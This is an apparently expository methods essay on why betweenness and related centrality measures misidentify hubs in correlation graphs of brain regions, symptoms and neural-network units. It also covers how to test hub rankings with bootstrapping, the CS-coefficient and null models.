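Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and network flow*, sorted the processes that can run on a network by the routes they take and by how they spread. There are four kinds of route:

| Route | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geodesic | Always a shortest path | A parcel with a known address |
| Path | Never repeats a node or an edge | An infection that leaves people immune |
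| Trail | May repeat a node, never an edge | Gossip, if nobody tells the same person twice |
| Walk | May repeat both | A banknote |

The spread can be a transfer, in which the item leaves one node when it arrives at the next. It can also be a replication, in which the sender keeps a copy and passes others on, either to one neighbour at a time or to all at once (a broadcast). Betweenness fits transfers along shortest paths, such as parcel delivery. Bockholt and Zweig point out that it also assumes every pair of nodes exchanges the same amount of traffic.

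Shortest-path measures are a poor match for nervous systems and artificial networks, even if the edges are real connections, because both systems broadcast signals rather than route them along the shortest path to a destination. A neuron's spike goes to all its synaptic targets, and a unit in a feedforward network sends its value to every unit it has an outgoing weight to.

Such a mismatch can matter even when people try to take the shortest route. Bockholt and Zweig used records of a game in which players move from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. Players can get from "Train" to "Apple" in three clicks, but none of the five recorded players did. All five went through "Food", which is on none of the shortest routes. When Bockholt and Zweig replaced the standard assumptions with observed behaviour in four datasets of real traffic, the overall rankings stayed fairly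 similar. However, individual nodes moved a lot, including some near the top, where a search for hubs looks.

Two units in a correlation graph can share an edge without anything passing between them, so a shortest path through the graph need not be a route that anything travels. Psychologists have debated the same problem in symptom networks, which they also estimate from correlations. In *What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?*, Bringmann, Elmer and colleagues (2019) concluded that betweenness and closeness are especially unsuitable for these networks, partly because flows and shortest paths may not correspond to how psychological variables relate.

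### A relay and a sum

Two examples with three units each show the problem. In the first, A drives B and B drives C, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step. Correlations multiply along this chain, so A and C correlate at 0.64. All of A's influence on C passes through B, so B should have a betweenness of 1, the maximum for three units.

In the second case, B = A + C + noise, where A, C and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. B then has a variance of 3, and its correlation with both A and C is 1/√3, or about 0.577. The correlation between A and C is 0. Nothing passes from A to C, so B should score 0.

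Computing betweenness on the full graph requires converting correlations into lengths, with stronger correlations giving shorter lengths. Unit B's betweenness increases if the route from unit A to unit C through B is shorter than the direct edge between A and C. The table compares four conversions.

| Edge length | Relay: direct | Relay: via B | B scores | Sum: direct | Sum: via B | B scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
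| 1 − r | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1/r | 1.56 | 2.50 | 0 | infinite | 3.46 | 1 |
| −log r | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.5 | infinite | 1.10 | 1 |
| √(2(1 − r)) | 0.85 | 1.26 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.84 | 0 |

The first two conversions give the opposite of the correct result in both cases. The third gives the relay half a point for a tie but still ranks the sum above it.

This isn't an accident of the numbers. With 1 − r, the route through B is shorter only if

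$$r_{AC} < r_{AB}+r_{BC}-1$$

In a relay, r_AC equals r_AB × r_BC, which exceeds the right-hand side by (1 − r_AB)(1 − r_BC). That product is positive for any correlations below 1, so B gains no betweenness. Likewise, every unit in a chain of any length has a betweenness of 0 if the graph keeps every edge.

If units A and C are correlated only through unit B, their correlation is the product of their correlations with B. When edge length is 1/r, the shortest path from A to C then passes through B only if B's two correlations add up to less than 1. B has a betweenness of 1 when both correlations are 0.4 but 0 when both are 0.8, so the weaker relay is the one identified as a hub.

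Of the four lengths, only the logarithm can sensibly be added along a chain, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying correlations. The direct edge then ties with every route through some or all of the units in between. Each of those units lies on half of the tied routes, so it gets half the score it would have in the true chain, and the ranking is correct. But the tie requires correlations to multiply exactly, and correlations estimated from data never do. In a chain A-B-C, the route through B is shorter than the direct edge whenever r_AC < r_AB × r_BC, so sampling error alone determines whether B scores 0 or 1.

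A threshold changes the results again, because removing the direct A–C edge forces any remaining path between A and C through B. In an unweighted graph with a threshold of 0.7, the relay loses only its A–C edge and B correctly scores 1, while the sum loses all its edges and B correctly scores 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the relay keeps all three edges and B wrongly scores 0, while the sum keeps two and B wrongly scores 1.

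Whether 0.7 is the better threshold depends on the strength of the relay's links. If they are 0.5, A and C correlate at 0.25, and B scores only with a threshold between 0.25 and 0.5. Every threshold in that range also gives the sum a score of 1. *Networks*, a comparison of pairwise and multivariate measures, describes a regular and a random network, each with 80 nodes, in which every direct link has the same partial correlation. A threshold separates direct from indirect links in both. It is not guaranteed to do so when links differ in strength, as Masuda and colleagues' two trios of units showed earlier.

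### Why a true distance gives every unit zero

The last row of the table is zero in both cases, and it would be zero for any set of units. The proof is short. Standardise each unit's activity and divide it by √L, where L is the number of columns in the activation table. Each unit is then a list of L numbers, which we can treat as a point u in L-dimensional space. The point lies at distance 1 from the origin, and the product u_i · u_j is the correlation r_ij. The squared distance between two points is

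$$\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2=\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\lVert u_j\rVert^2-2\,u_i\cdot u_j=2(1-r_{ij})$$

If r is the correlation between two units, √(2(1 − r)) is the straight-line distance between them as points on a sphere. A detour through a third point is longer than the straight line unless that point lies on the line between the other two. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so three different points on a sphere are never in line, and a detour through a third is always longer. Detours through several points are longer too, because removing each intermediate point shortens the route. On a complete graph, the only shortest path between two units is therefore the edge that joins them, and every unit has a betweenness of 0. The exception is perfectly correlated units, which occupy the same point and can produce ties.

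Any conversion that satisfies the triangle inequality has the same effect, apart from ties, so nonzero betweenness on a complete correlation graph comes from a conversion that breaks it. The popular conversion 1 − r breaks it because it is half the *squared* distance. By the law of cosines, a detour through B is shorter in squared distance only if the triangle has an obtuse angle at B. Betweenness under 1 − r therefore mostly reflects how many obtuse angles a unit forms with the others. This is a real geometric property of the data, but it does not measure anything moving between units.

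When every pair of units is connected and edge lengths are a true distance, no path between two units is shorter than the direct edge, so every unit's betweenness score is zero, barring ties. Researchers rarely notice these zeros because most of them threshold the graph first. Once the threshold removes an edge, any shortest path between its two ends has to go through other units, so the betweenness scores depend on which edges the threshold removed.

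### Triangles and false shortcuts

Relays go wrong because A and C correlate even though they have no direct link. Gotts (2016), in teaching slides on brain imaging, draws the chain A–B–C and notes that A and C will often appear connected too. For strong correlations this is a mathematical necessity. Novelli and Lizier (2021), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, give the lower bound:

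$$r_{AC}\;\ge\; r_{AB}\,r_{BC}-\sqrt{1-r_{AB}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{BC}^2}$$

If r_AB and r_BC are positive, the right-hand side is above zero when r_AB² + r_BC² > 1. This condition follows from moving the square roots to the other side and squaring both sides, because the term r_AB² × r_BC² then cancels. Two equal correlations must therefore exceed 0.707 to guarantee that A and C correlate positively. The relay's squares add up to 1.28, so A and C must correlate at 0.28 or more. The sum's squares add up to only 0.67, so the correlation between A and C can be 0. Without the noise, B would correlate with both A and C at exactly the 0.707 limit.

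Below the limit, A and C can be uncorrelated, but Epskamp and Fried (2016) say in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* that few causal structures produce this pattern. They mention two. In the first, B is a common effect of A and C, as in the sum. In the second, A and B share one hidden variable, and B and C share another that is independent of the first. In both, B lies on the shortest path but carries nothing from A to C.

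In practice, the correlation between a node's neighbours is usually well above the bound, according to Novelli and Lizier's account of *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore, 2012). Zalesky and colleagues found that correlation by itself makes networks more clustered than random ones, so a correlation graph contains many triangles even when the underlying system has no special tendency to form them. When correlation alone creates the third edge of a triangle, that edge directly connects two neighbours of the middle unit, and the shortest path between them no longer passes through that unit.

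Novelli and Lizier tested how well pairwise measures recover hubs from simulated activity. They built networks of 200 nodes by adding one node at a time and linking it to two existing nodes, with a preference for those that already had many links. This produces a few hubs with up to about 50 links. They then tried to recover the networks from 10,000 time samples. One method was pairwise mutual information, which for these data depends only on the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, with a separate significance test for each pair. On average, it found fewer than 40% of the true links, and fewer than 40% of the links it reported were true. It also underestimated the betweenness of every node. Bivariate transfer entropy, a directed pairwise measure, did particularly badly on the most central nodes and often left true hubs indistinguishable from peripheral nodes.

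More data does not fix this, because weak indirect associations are real and pass a significance test once there are enough samples. In simulated activity on a macaque brain network of 71 regions and 746 connections, the precision of both pairwise methods fell substantially as recordings got longer. *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data* reports a similar effect on the small-world index, which depends heavily on triangles. Pairwise correlations inflated the index in all four simulated network types, apparently more so as the number of observations grew.

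The simulations cover only the error in which a true hub loses its score. They provide less evidence about the other error, in which the sum gains a score it shouldn't have.

### Partial correlations

The most direct remedy is to change the edges from plain to partial correlations. For three units, the partial correlation of A and C, with B held constant, is

$$r_{AC\cdot B}=\frac{r_{AC}-r_{AB}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

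For larger sets, Epskamp and Fried compute all the partial correlations at once from K, the inverse of the covariance matrix, as −K_ij/√(K_ii K_jj). Taking lengths as the reciprocal of the absolute partial correlation gives the right answer in both cases:

| | A–B and B–C | A–C | Direct length | Length via B | B scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0.62 | 0 | infinite | 3.20 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.71 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |

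In the relay, partial correlation removes the direct edge between A and C because A adds no information about C beyond what B provides. Epskamp and Fried interpret a missing edge like this as predictive mediation, meaning that A may help predict C, but only through B. A path in a partial correlation graph therefore has an interpretation that a path in a correlation graph lacks, although this doesn't justify adding up reciprocals along it.

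The repair is less satisfying for the sum, because it depends on an edge between two independent units, A and C. If we know the value of B, a high A makes a low C more likely, so holding B constant creates a correlation of −0.5 between them. Epskamp and Fried warn that conditioning on a common effect can create edges in this way. Here the false edge is shorter than the path through B, so the shortest path no longer passes through B. If a researcher drops negative edges before computing betweenness, B scores 1 again. The repair also fails if the noise in B has a variance above 3, because the false edge is then longer than the path through B. With lengths of −log |r|, the two routes are equally long at any level of noise.

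Hidden causes are a bigger problem, since a partial correlation controls only for units that someone recorded. Hallquist, Wright and Molenaar (2019), in *Problems with centrality measures in psychopathology symptom networks*, start from the question of whether symptoms occur together because of a shared latent factor or because they influence one another. The same question arises for units that all receive input from an earlier layer. Suppose a hidden signal correlates with B at 0.9 and with A and C at 0.3 each, and explains everything the three have in common, so that nothing passes through B. The correlations are then 0.27 for A and B, 0.27 for B and C, and 0.09 for A and C. With edge lengths of 1/r, the route from A to C through B has a length of 7.4, against 11.1 for the direct edge. B therefore gets a betweenness of 1 because it follows the hidden signal most closely. Partial correlation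 strengthens this false result, since the route through B now has a length of 7.8, against 54 for the direct edge.

A shortage of data is another problem. The covariance matrix has an inverse only if there are more independent observations than units, and successive tokens or brain scans aren't independent. Epskamp and Fried state that their method assumes independent cases and ignores dependence over time.

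Regularisation is the standard way around the shortage. The graphical LASSO estimates K with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which shrinks them and sets many to exactly zero. If the penalty is too weak, false edges stay in, and if it is too strong, true ones drop out, so choosing its strength raises much the same difficulty as choosing a threshold. In *An Adaptive Graphical Lasso Approach to Modeling Symptom Networks*, Amona, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) estimated a network of 41 symptoms from 19 Eritrean migrants, ranked the symptoms by centrality, and suggested some of them, including apparent bridges, as possible targets for treatment. Forty-one symptoms form 820 pairs, while 19 people supply 779 scores. The penalty makes the calculation possible, but a graph with more potential edges than data points depends heavily on the assumption that most of those edges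 are absent.

Evidence from larger brain datasets supports using the inverse covariance for the edges. *Revisiting correlation-based functional connectivity and its relationship with structural connectivity* used recordings from 100 people and found that connectivity based on the inverse covariance matches the brain's anatomy better than correlation does. Betweenness can still be uninformative on the resulting graph, because partial correlations tend to be tiny. In *An Efficient and Reliable Statistical Method for Estimating Functional Connectivity*, which covers 232 regions and 515 people, the averaged full correlations range from −0.45 to 0.83, but the averaged partial correlations range only from −0.03 to 0.18. With lengths of 1 − r, every edge in the partial correlation graph is between 0.82 and 1.03 long. Any detour is at least 1.64 long, so if the graph keeps all its edges, the direct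 edge is always shortest and every region has a betweenness of zero. With reciprocals of absolute values as lengths, a detour is at least 11.1 long, so the ranking would depend entirely on pairs with partial correlations below 0.09, the weakest in the matrix.

Novelli and Lizier's preferred method, multivariate transfer entropy, applies similar logic to time series. For each node, it searches for the smallest set of other nodes whose past helps predict that node's next state, assessing each candidate given those already chosen. In their 200-node simulation with 10,000 samples, it was the only method that preserved the nodes' betweenness. With 1,000 samples, it missed more true links. These simulations had nearly ideal conditions, since they recorded every node and mostly used simple linear dynamics. Precision dropped in a more realistic model of brain activity.

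### Using more than the shortest route

Another response is to keep the edges but drop the assumption that traffic follows shortest paths. Freeman and colleagues' flow betweenness treats each edge as a pipe and measures how much of the maximum flow between two nodes passes through a third. Newman argues in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* that this still assumes traffic takes an ideal route. He proposes the opposite extreme, in which a message moves to a random neighbour at each step until it reaches its target. A unit's score is the net number of times the message passes through it, so passes back and forth cancel out.

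Newman proved that this equals the current in an electrical circuit. Put a resistor on every edge, feed one unit of current in at node s and take it out at node t. The voltages V satisfy

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(V_i-V_j)=\delta_{is}-\delta_{it}$$

where δ_is is 1 if i is the source and 0 otherwise, and δ_it does the same for the target. Except at s and t, the equation says that as much current leaves a node as enters it. The current through node i is half the sum of the absolute currents on its edges, and averaging over all pairs s and t gives its betweenness. Current uses every route but prefers short ones, which solves a real problem with the original measure. If two groups have a direct link from one member of each, and a third person knows both of those members, shortest paths never go through the third person. Some of the current does.

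Communicability is a related idea. It counts all walks between two nodes and divides the number of walks of length k by k!, which makes long walks count for very little. In matrix form the total is

$$e^{A}=I+A+\frac{A^2}{2!}+\frac{A^3}{3!}+\cdots$$

A unit's communicability betweenness for a pair is the share of this total that disappears when we delete the unit's edges.

We can apply all three to the relay and the sum by using the correlations as pipe capacities, as conductances (the reciprocals of resistances) and as the entries of A:

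| Measure | Relay: B | Relay: A, C | Sum: B | Sum: A, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 | 0 |
| Current flow | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| Communicability | 0.44 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.05 |

The relay now ranks above its neighbours, where before they all scored zero. The sum still gets the maximum score on all three measures because it correlates with two units that don't correlate with each other. No model of flow over the same correlation matrix can distinguish this pattern from a channel between the two units. If we compute current flow from the absolute partial correlations instead, the relay scores 1 and the sum 0.41, so changing the edges helps more here than changing the flow model.

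In a large dense graph, these measures also become much less able to distinguish units. If N nodes all have equal edges to one another, each node carries just 1/N of the current between any two others. Unequal weights produce differences, but these mostly favour units with high overall correlations, which strength already measures with very little computation. Newman puts the work for current flow at (M + N) × N² for M edges, which is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ steps for a layer of 5,120 coordinates with every correlation kept. Brandes's algorithm for shortest paths needs about 6.7 × 10¹⁰.

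### Negative correlations

Everything so far has assumed mostly positive correlations, but negative ones cause problems for most conversions from correlation to length. The logarithm of a negative number is not real, so it can't be used as a length. The reciprocal gives a negative length, and since going back and forth along a negative edge makes a route shorter each time, there is no shortest path. The conversion 1 − r gives a positive length, but it places a unit with a correlation of −0.8 further away (1.8) than an uncorrelated one (1).

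The sign of a unit is often arbitrary, because flipping the sign of a hidden-state coordinate, and of all the weights that read from it and write to it, can leave a network's output the same. Such a flip should not change which unit is the hub. Flipping C in the earlier sum gives B = A − C + noise. B now correlates with A at 0.577 and with C at −0.577, and A and C remain independent. Under 1 − r, the edge from B to C has a length of 1.58, while the route from B to A to C has a length of 0.42 + 1 = 1.42. The shortest path between B and C therefore runs through A, even though A is independent of C, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. If we drop the negative edge, every unit scores 0, and if we take absolute values, B scores 1 as before.

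Absolute values at least give the same result if a unit's sign is flipped, and they are still commonly used. Pomarico, Magnifico and colleagues (2026), in *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks*, trained a classifier on grey matter measurements from people with schizophrenia, people with bipolar disorder and healthy controls. They used the absolute values of correlations inside the classifier as edge weights and looked for brain regions that act as hubs on several centrality measures. They state that the weights represent interactions the classifier has learned, rather than anatomical or functional connections. A path through such a graph therefore doesn't correspond to a route through the brain.

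If edges use the absolute values of correlations, a path doesn't distinguish units that rise together from units that move in opposite directions. *The Differential Role of Central and Bridge Symptoms in Deactivating Psychopathological Networks* notes that common centrality measures may not handle negative weights adequately. It leaves out betweenness and closeness because they have been unstable in networks of this kind.

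### Betweenness as a description

Betweenness can reasonably be defended as a structural property of the graph, like its number of triangles, rather than a measure of traffic. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* treats centrality as a node's involvement in the walks in a graph, whether or not anything moves along them. On this view, a high betweenness score just means that a unit links parts of the graph that are otherwise far apart.

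This description is accurate for the sum, because B shares activity with two units that have nothing in common. A researcher may well want to find such units, such as a learned feature that responds to both legal language and cooking terms, or a brain region that combines two independent inputs. But the score is not evidence that B passes information from one side to the other or controls what gets through. The relay does both, yet with links of 0.8 it scores 0 on the full graph under three of the four conversions and only 0.5 under the logarithm.

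Even when the score serves only as a description, it needs to be reported with the conversion, the threshold and the treatment of negative values, since each can change which unit ranks first. Joyce and colleagues also found that betweenness detected connector hubs poorly, which is another reason for caution. A researcher who wants to use neither paths nor modules can count, for each unit, the pairs of other units that both correlate with it above, say, 0.5 and with each other below 0.1. The two cut-offs are arbitrary, but they are explicit, and readers are unlikely to mistake the count for a measure of information flow.

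## Testing a hub ranking by simulation, resampling and null models

Researchers rank units on a graph estimated from one sample of data, and another sample would have given a somewhat different graph, even with a suitable measure and a defensible edge rule. Psychologists who build networks of symptoms have developed several checks for this sampling variation. Their nodes are questionnaire items and their cases are people, but the checks apply to any table of units and measurements.

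### Eight equal nodes with unequal scores

Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried (2016), in *Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy*, simulated data for 500 people from a network in which all nodes are equally central on every measure. The true network is a ring of eight nodes, each connected to its two neighbours, and every edge is a partial correlation of the same absolute size. They then estimated the network from the data with the graphical LASSO. The estimate closely resembled the true ring, but strength, closeness and betweenness all differed between nodes. A researcher who saw only the estimate could easily have declared some nodes hubs.

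Betweenness is particularly sensitive to sampling error in a ring. If a ring has eight equally long edges, each node has a betweenness of 4.5. (Epskamp and Fried give the value as 0 for a similar ring, but nodes that aren't neighbours can only reach each other through other nodes.) Of the 4.5 points, 3 come from pairs with a single shortest path. The other 1.5 come from three pairs of opposite nodes, which are four steps apart in both directions, so each node in between gets half a point per pair. Any sampling error breaks the tie between the two routes, giving the nodes on one side a whole point and those on the other side nothing. A node's score can therefore range from 3 to 6 even if the estimate contains exactly the right edges.

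The usual plots make such differences look more important than they are because they show centralities as z-scores, which always have a standard deviation of 1, however little the nodes differ.

### One added edge

An edge that wrongly appears or disappears does more damage. Take the seven-unit graph, in which unit 4 joins two triangles, and add an edge between units 2 and 6:

| | Units 1, 7 | Units 2, 6 | Units 3, 5 | Unit 4 |
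|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree before | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Degree after | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Betweenness before | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Betweenness after | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |

Unit 4 drops from first place to fifth on betweenness, although none of its own edges has changed. The new edge changes the degrees of only two units, but it reroutes some or all of the shortest paths for 8 of the 21 pairs of units. The correlation between the scores before and after the change is 0.10 for betweenness and 0.55 for degree.

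An edge whose true correlation is close to the threshold can easily appear in one dataset and be missing from another. Suppose the true correlation between units 2 and 6 is 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5. With 256 independent tokens, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05, so the edge will appear in roughly four datasets out of ten.

### Why bootstrap intervals for centrality are biased

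The bootstrap is the standard way to estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample. It draws cases at random with replacement until the draw is as large as the dataset, then repeats the whole analysis on it. After perhaps 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results is taken as a confidence interval. This works for single edge weights, but Epskamp and colleagues found that for centralities, both estimation from a sample and bootstrapping produce biased distributions, even without regularisation, so the middle 95% isn't a true confidence interval.

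The absolute value in the usual definition of strength is one source of bias. If 768 independent units are recorded at 256 independent tokens, every unit has a true strength of 0. But the estimated correlations have an average absolute value of about 0.05, and each unit has 767 of them, so its estimated strength is about 38. Each bootstrap draw adds a second round of error, which raises the average absolute correlation to about 0.07 and the strength to about 54. The resulting interval is therefore centered near 54, far from the true value of 0.

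Amona and colleagues' network of 41 symptoms, estimated from 19 Eritrean migrants, shows how this can mislead. They bootstrapped it 1,000 times, although a resample of 19 people contains only about 12 different people. For the top-ranked symptoms, the average bootstrapped strength exceeded the original estimate by 0.95 to 1.3. They took the similar size of these differences as a sign of reliability, but the bias would also raise every symptom's strength by a similar amount.

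The rankings also differ between the original network and the bootstrap. Nausea and reliving past experiences had the highest strength in the original network. PTSD before migration, feeling upset, a sense of terror, and tension led in the bootstrap, though none of them had stood out on strength before. Amona and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a "stable and reproducible structure". Before calling a ranking stable, researchers should at least check that the same units lead in both analyses.

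### Dropping cases and the CS-coefficient

Because of the bias, Epskamp and colleagues turned from the scores themselves to their order. Their case-dropping bootstrap removes a share of the cases at random, estimates the network again from the rest, and correlates the new centralities with the original ones. It repeats this many times for each of several shares. The correlation stability coefficient, or CS-coefficient, summarises the outcome:

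$$CS=\max\{\,p : P\big(\mathrm{corr}(c,\,c^{(p)})\ge 0.7\big)\ge 0.95\,\}$$

Here c is the list of centralities from all the data, and c^(p) is the list from a random subset that leaves out a share p of the cases. A CS-coefficient of 0.4 means that if a researcher dropped 40% of the cases, the centralities from the remaining cases would have a 95% chance of correlating at least 0.7 with the original ones.

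| Data | People | Nodes | Strength | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ring | 500 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PTSD symptoms (Epskamp and colleagues) | 359 | 17 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PTSD symptoms (Epskamp and Fried) | 221 | 20 | 0.516 | 0.204 | 0.05 |

The usual advice is to interpret a ranking only if its coefficient is at least 0.25, and preferably at least 0.5. By this standard, only strength is usable in the two real datasets. The coefficient for betweenness is no higher in those datasets than in the ring, which has no hubs.

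The cut-offs come from a simulation with 24,000 datasets. Epskamp and colleagues started from rings of ten nodes and randomly rewired between none and all of the edges. Rewiring more edges made the true centralities more unequal. They then generated samples of 100 to 5,000 people. The coefficient rose with sample size in the rewired networks but stayed low at every sample size in the intact rings, where about three quarters of the values were below 0.25.

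About a quarter of the networks without any true differences passed the lower cut-off, so it is lenient. Epskamp and colleagues call the cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary". Their simulations covered networks of 5, 10 and 20 nodes, and the same values may not suit a layer with thousands of units. A low coefficient can mean either that the data are too noisy or that the units are about equally central.

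Dropping cases can also change how the network is estimated, because the criterion that sets the LASSO penalty favours sparser networks in smaller samples. When Epskamp and Fried kept only 50 of their 221 people, the estimated network had no edges, so every node tied at zero centrality. Part of the instability in such data therefore comes from the penalty.

The main weakness of the CS-coefficient for finding hubs is that it depends on the whole ranking. If the top ten of 100 units reverse their order and the rest keep their ranks, the rank correlation between the two lists is still 0.998. A single extreme unit can also keep the correlation high. In *Module control of network analysis in psychopathology*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 37 questionnaire items from 2,773 students. When they kept only 10% of the students, the strengths still correlated at more than 0.8 on average with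 the originals. But one sleep item had an average strength 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. With an outlier like that, the correlation would be close to 0.5 even if the other 36 items swapped their scores at random. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that the sleep item ranks first, but weaker evidence about the order of the other items.

### Testing whether one unit beats another

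The claim that unit A is more central than unit B needs its own test. Epskamp and colleagues compute the difference between the two centralities in each ordinary bootstrap draw and check whether the middle 95% of these differences includes zero. In their simulated rings, at most 5% of comparisons gave a false positive. The test is somewhat conservative, so it misses some real differences, and a non-significant result doesn't show that two nodes are equally central.

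In the data from 359 women, upsetting thoughts or images had the highest strength of any symptom, significantly higher than that of almost half of the others. No two symptoms differed significantly in closeness or betweenness.

The test doesn't scale well to artificial networks, because 768 units form 294,528 pairs. If all units were equally central, testing every pair at the 5% level could produce up to about 14,700 false differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but a bootstrap interval at the resulting level needs at least 12 million draws. Epskamp and colleagues already consider such corrections infeasible for a network of 20 nodes. It makes more sense to count how often each unit ranks near the top.

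### Bootstrapping a ranking of model units

In a language model, the cases are usually tokens. Tokens from the same document are far from independent, so a researcher should resample whole documents.

Whether we resample tokens or documents can greatly change the estimated uncertainty of a correlation. Suppose a collection has 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and five of the documents are legal texts. Two units vary independently within each document, but the average activation of both is three within-document standard deviations higher in legal texts than elsewhere. Over the whole collection they correlate at 0.30. If we resample single tokens, each draw contains about 5% legal tokens, and the correlation stays between 0.29 and 0.31. If we resample documents, a draw typically contains one to ten legal texts, and the correlation ranges from 0.08 to 0.45. Only the second range estimates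 how much the correlation would vary across collections of the same kind.

A bootstrapped ranking then takes the following steps.

1. Before looking at any results, fix the layer, the set of units, the edge rule, the centrality measure, and the number k of top units to report.
2. Run the model on all D documents. For each document, store the number of tokens, the sum of each unit's activations and squared activations, and the sum of the products for each pair of units. With 768 units this is about 300,000 numbers per document, and it means that the model only has to run once.
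3. Draw D documents at random with replacement.
4. Add up the stored sums for the documents drawn, compute the correlation matrix from them, and build the graph with the same edge rule as before.
5. Compute the centralities and rank all the units. Tied units share their average rank.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 1,000 times.
7. For each unit, report the rank in the full data, the range that contains the middle 95% of its bootstrapped ranks, and the share of draws in which it made the top k.

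The output might look like this for three of 768 units, again with invented numbers:

| Unit | Rank in full data | Middle 95% of ranks | Share of draws in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1–4 | 100% |
| Q | 2 | 1–210 | 58% |
| R | 13 | 8–19 | 12% |

Unit P's position is secure. Unit Q probably ranks second because of a handful of documents, and the researcher should find out which ones. Unit R always ranks near the top, and its 12% is about nine times the 1.3% expected of a randomly chosen unit.

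These shares are not probabilities that a unit truly belongs in the top ten, because every draw comes from the same data and shares its sampling error. If two units are equally central and their estimated scores have normal, unbiased errors, one will lead in the full data by chance. That unit will also lead in 75% of the bootstrap draws on average, and in at least 95% of them in one dataset out of ten. A useful further check is to split the documents into two halves, rank the units separately in each, and count how many appear in both top tens. Two random top tens from 768 units would share 0.13 units on average.

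Pomarico and colleagues did something similar for the brain regions in their classifiers of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They split the data at random 15 times, trained on 80% of the people each time, and computed five centralities for each region. The centralities varied less from run to run than the regions' Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs. They see this as support for using the graph.

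Three things limit what the comparison shows. The Shapley values came from a different model, an ensemble of decision trees. The analysis also covers only the regions that a feature-selection algorithm picked in all 15 runs (12 for schizophrenia and 5 for bipolar disorder). This excluded regions whose importance depended on the split, which accounts for some of the stability. Any two training sets also shared about 80% of their people, so the runs would have agreed considerably anyway.

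### Edges that arise by chance

Some correlations pass a threshold by chance even when no two units are related. If units are independent and their activations roughly normal, correlations measured over 256 independent tokens fall beyond ±0.2 in about 0.13% of pairs. With 768 units, this gives about 380 edges, an average of one edge at each unit. About 280 units would have no edges, while the best-connected unit would have five or six and would rank first by degree purely by chance.

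Keeping a fixed share of the strongest edges does not prevent false hubs, because the graph has the same number of edges whatever the data. At a density of 1%, a graph of 768 independent units has 2,945 edges. The average unit has about eight edges, and the most connected has around 17.

Successive tokens usually resemble one another, which greatly increases the number of edges that arise by chance. If each unit's activation correlates at 0.77 with its own value one token earlier, and this dependence fades geometrically, then 256 tokens carry about as much information about a correlation as 64 independent ones. The expected number of chance edges beyond ±0.2 rises from 380 to about 33,000, or 11% of all pairs. Slow fluctuations in brain recordings have the same effect. Any estimate of the number of chance edges therefore has to account for dependence over time.

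### What each null model rules out

A null model keeps some properties of the data and randomises the rest to give a baseline that a hub's centrality must exceed. The baseline depends on which properties the model keeps.

| Null model | Keeps | Randomises | If a hub beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit's values shuffled separately | Each unit's set of values | Order in time and all correlations | Independent samples don't explain its edges |
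| Each unit's phases randomised separately | Each unit's mean, variance and dependence over time | Correlations between units | Slow fluctuations don't explain its edges either |
| Matched correlation matrices | Each unit's strength, on average | Which units it correlates with | Its strength alone doesn't explain its position |
| Untrained network, same inputs | Architecture and inputs | Learned weights | Training contributed to it |

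Shuffling is the weakest test because it destroys the dependence over time along with the correlations. In the example above, shuffling would give an estimate of about 380 chance edges, when the real number was 33,000.

Phase randomisation fixes this by writing each unit's activity as a sum of waves of different frequencies, then shifting each wave by a random amount while keeping its size. The shifts have to be different for each unit, because identical shifts would leave the correlations and the hub ranking unchanged. The method also makes the values roughly normally distributed, which is a poor match for sparse features that are zero at most tokens. For those, it is better to move each unit's whole series along by a random number of steps and wrap the end round to the beginning, which keeps the original values and most of their order.

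Beating either of these baselines shows only that a unit has real correlations, which is rarely in doubt. The configuration model of Masuda, Kojaku and Sano allows a more demanding test by generating random correlation matrices that preserve each unit's strength on average. Because these matrices reproduce strength, they can't be used to test whether a unit's strength is unusual, but they can show whether its betweenness or participation is higher than expected from its strength.

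Many researchers instead rewire the edges of the thresholded graph, as Joyce and colleagues did. This is easier but less suitable, because a rewired graph may be one that no set of correlations could produce. As Zalesky and colleagues showed, correlation by itself creates triangles, and random rewiring removes most of them. A correlation graph can therefore differ from its rewired versions just because it was built from correlations.

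Units can be tested against any of these baselines by generating 999 null graphs and recording the highest centrality in each. If the real graph were also produced by chance, the probability that any of its units would exceed all 999 values would be 1 in 1,000. Using the highest centrality from each null graph accounts for the number of units tested.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether a pattern has anything to do with learning. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) makes this comparison for a structure related to the hub graph. It maps which groups of neurons affect one another in tiny networks that sort points in the plane into four quadrants. An edge from one neuron to another means that suppressing the first noticeably changes the second. Larger elements, called simplices, represent several neurons whose joint suppression changes another neuron.

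In a network he designed by hand, each of these maps was small. After training, a network of the same shape produced maps with 24, 220, 132 and 38 elements for the four quadrants. Networks with random weights gave maps of comparable size, and five of the twelve untrained maps for this shape were larger than the trained map of the same quadrant. Bleher concludes that a map's size doesn't show that the network learned its structure.

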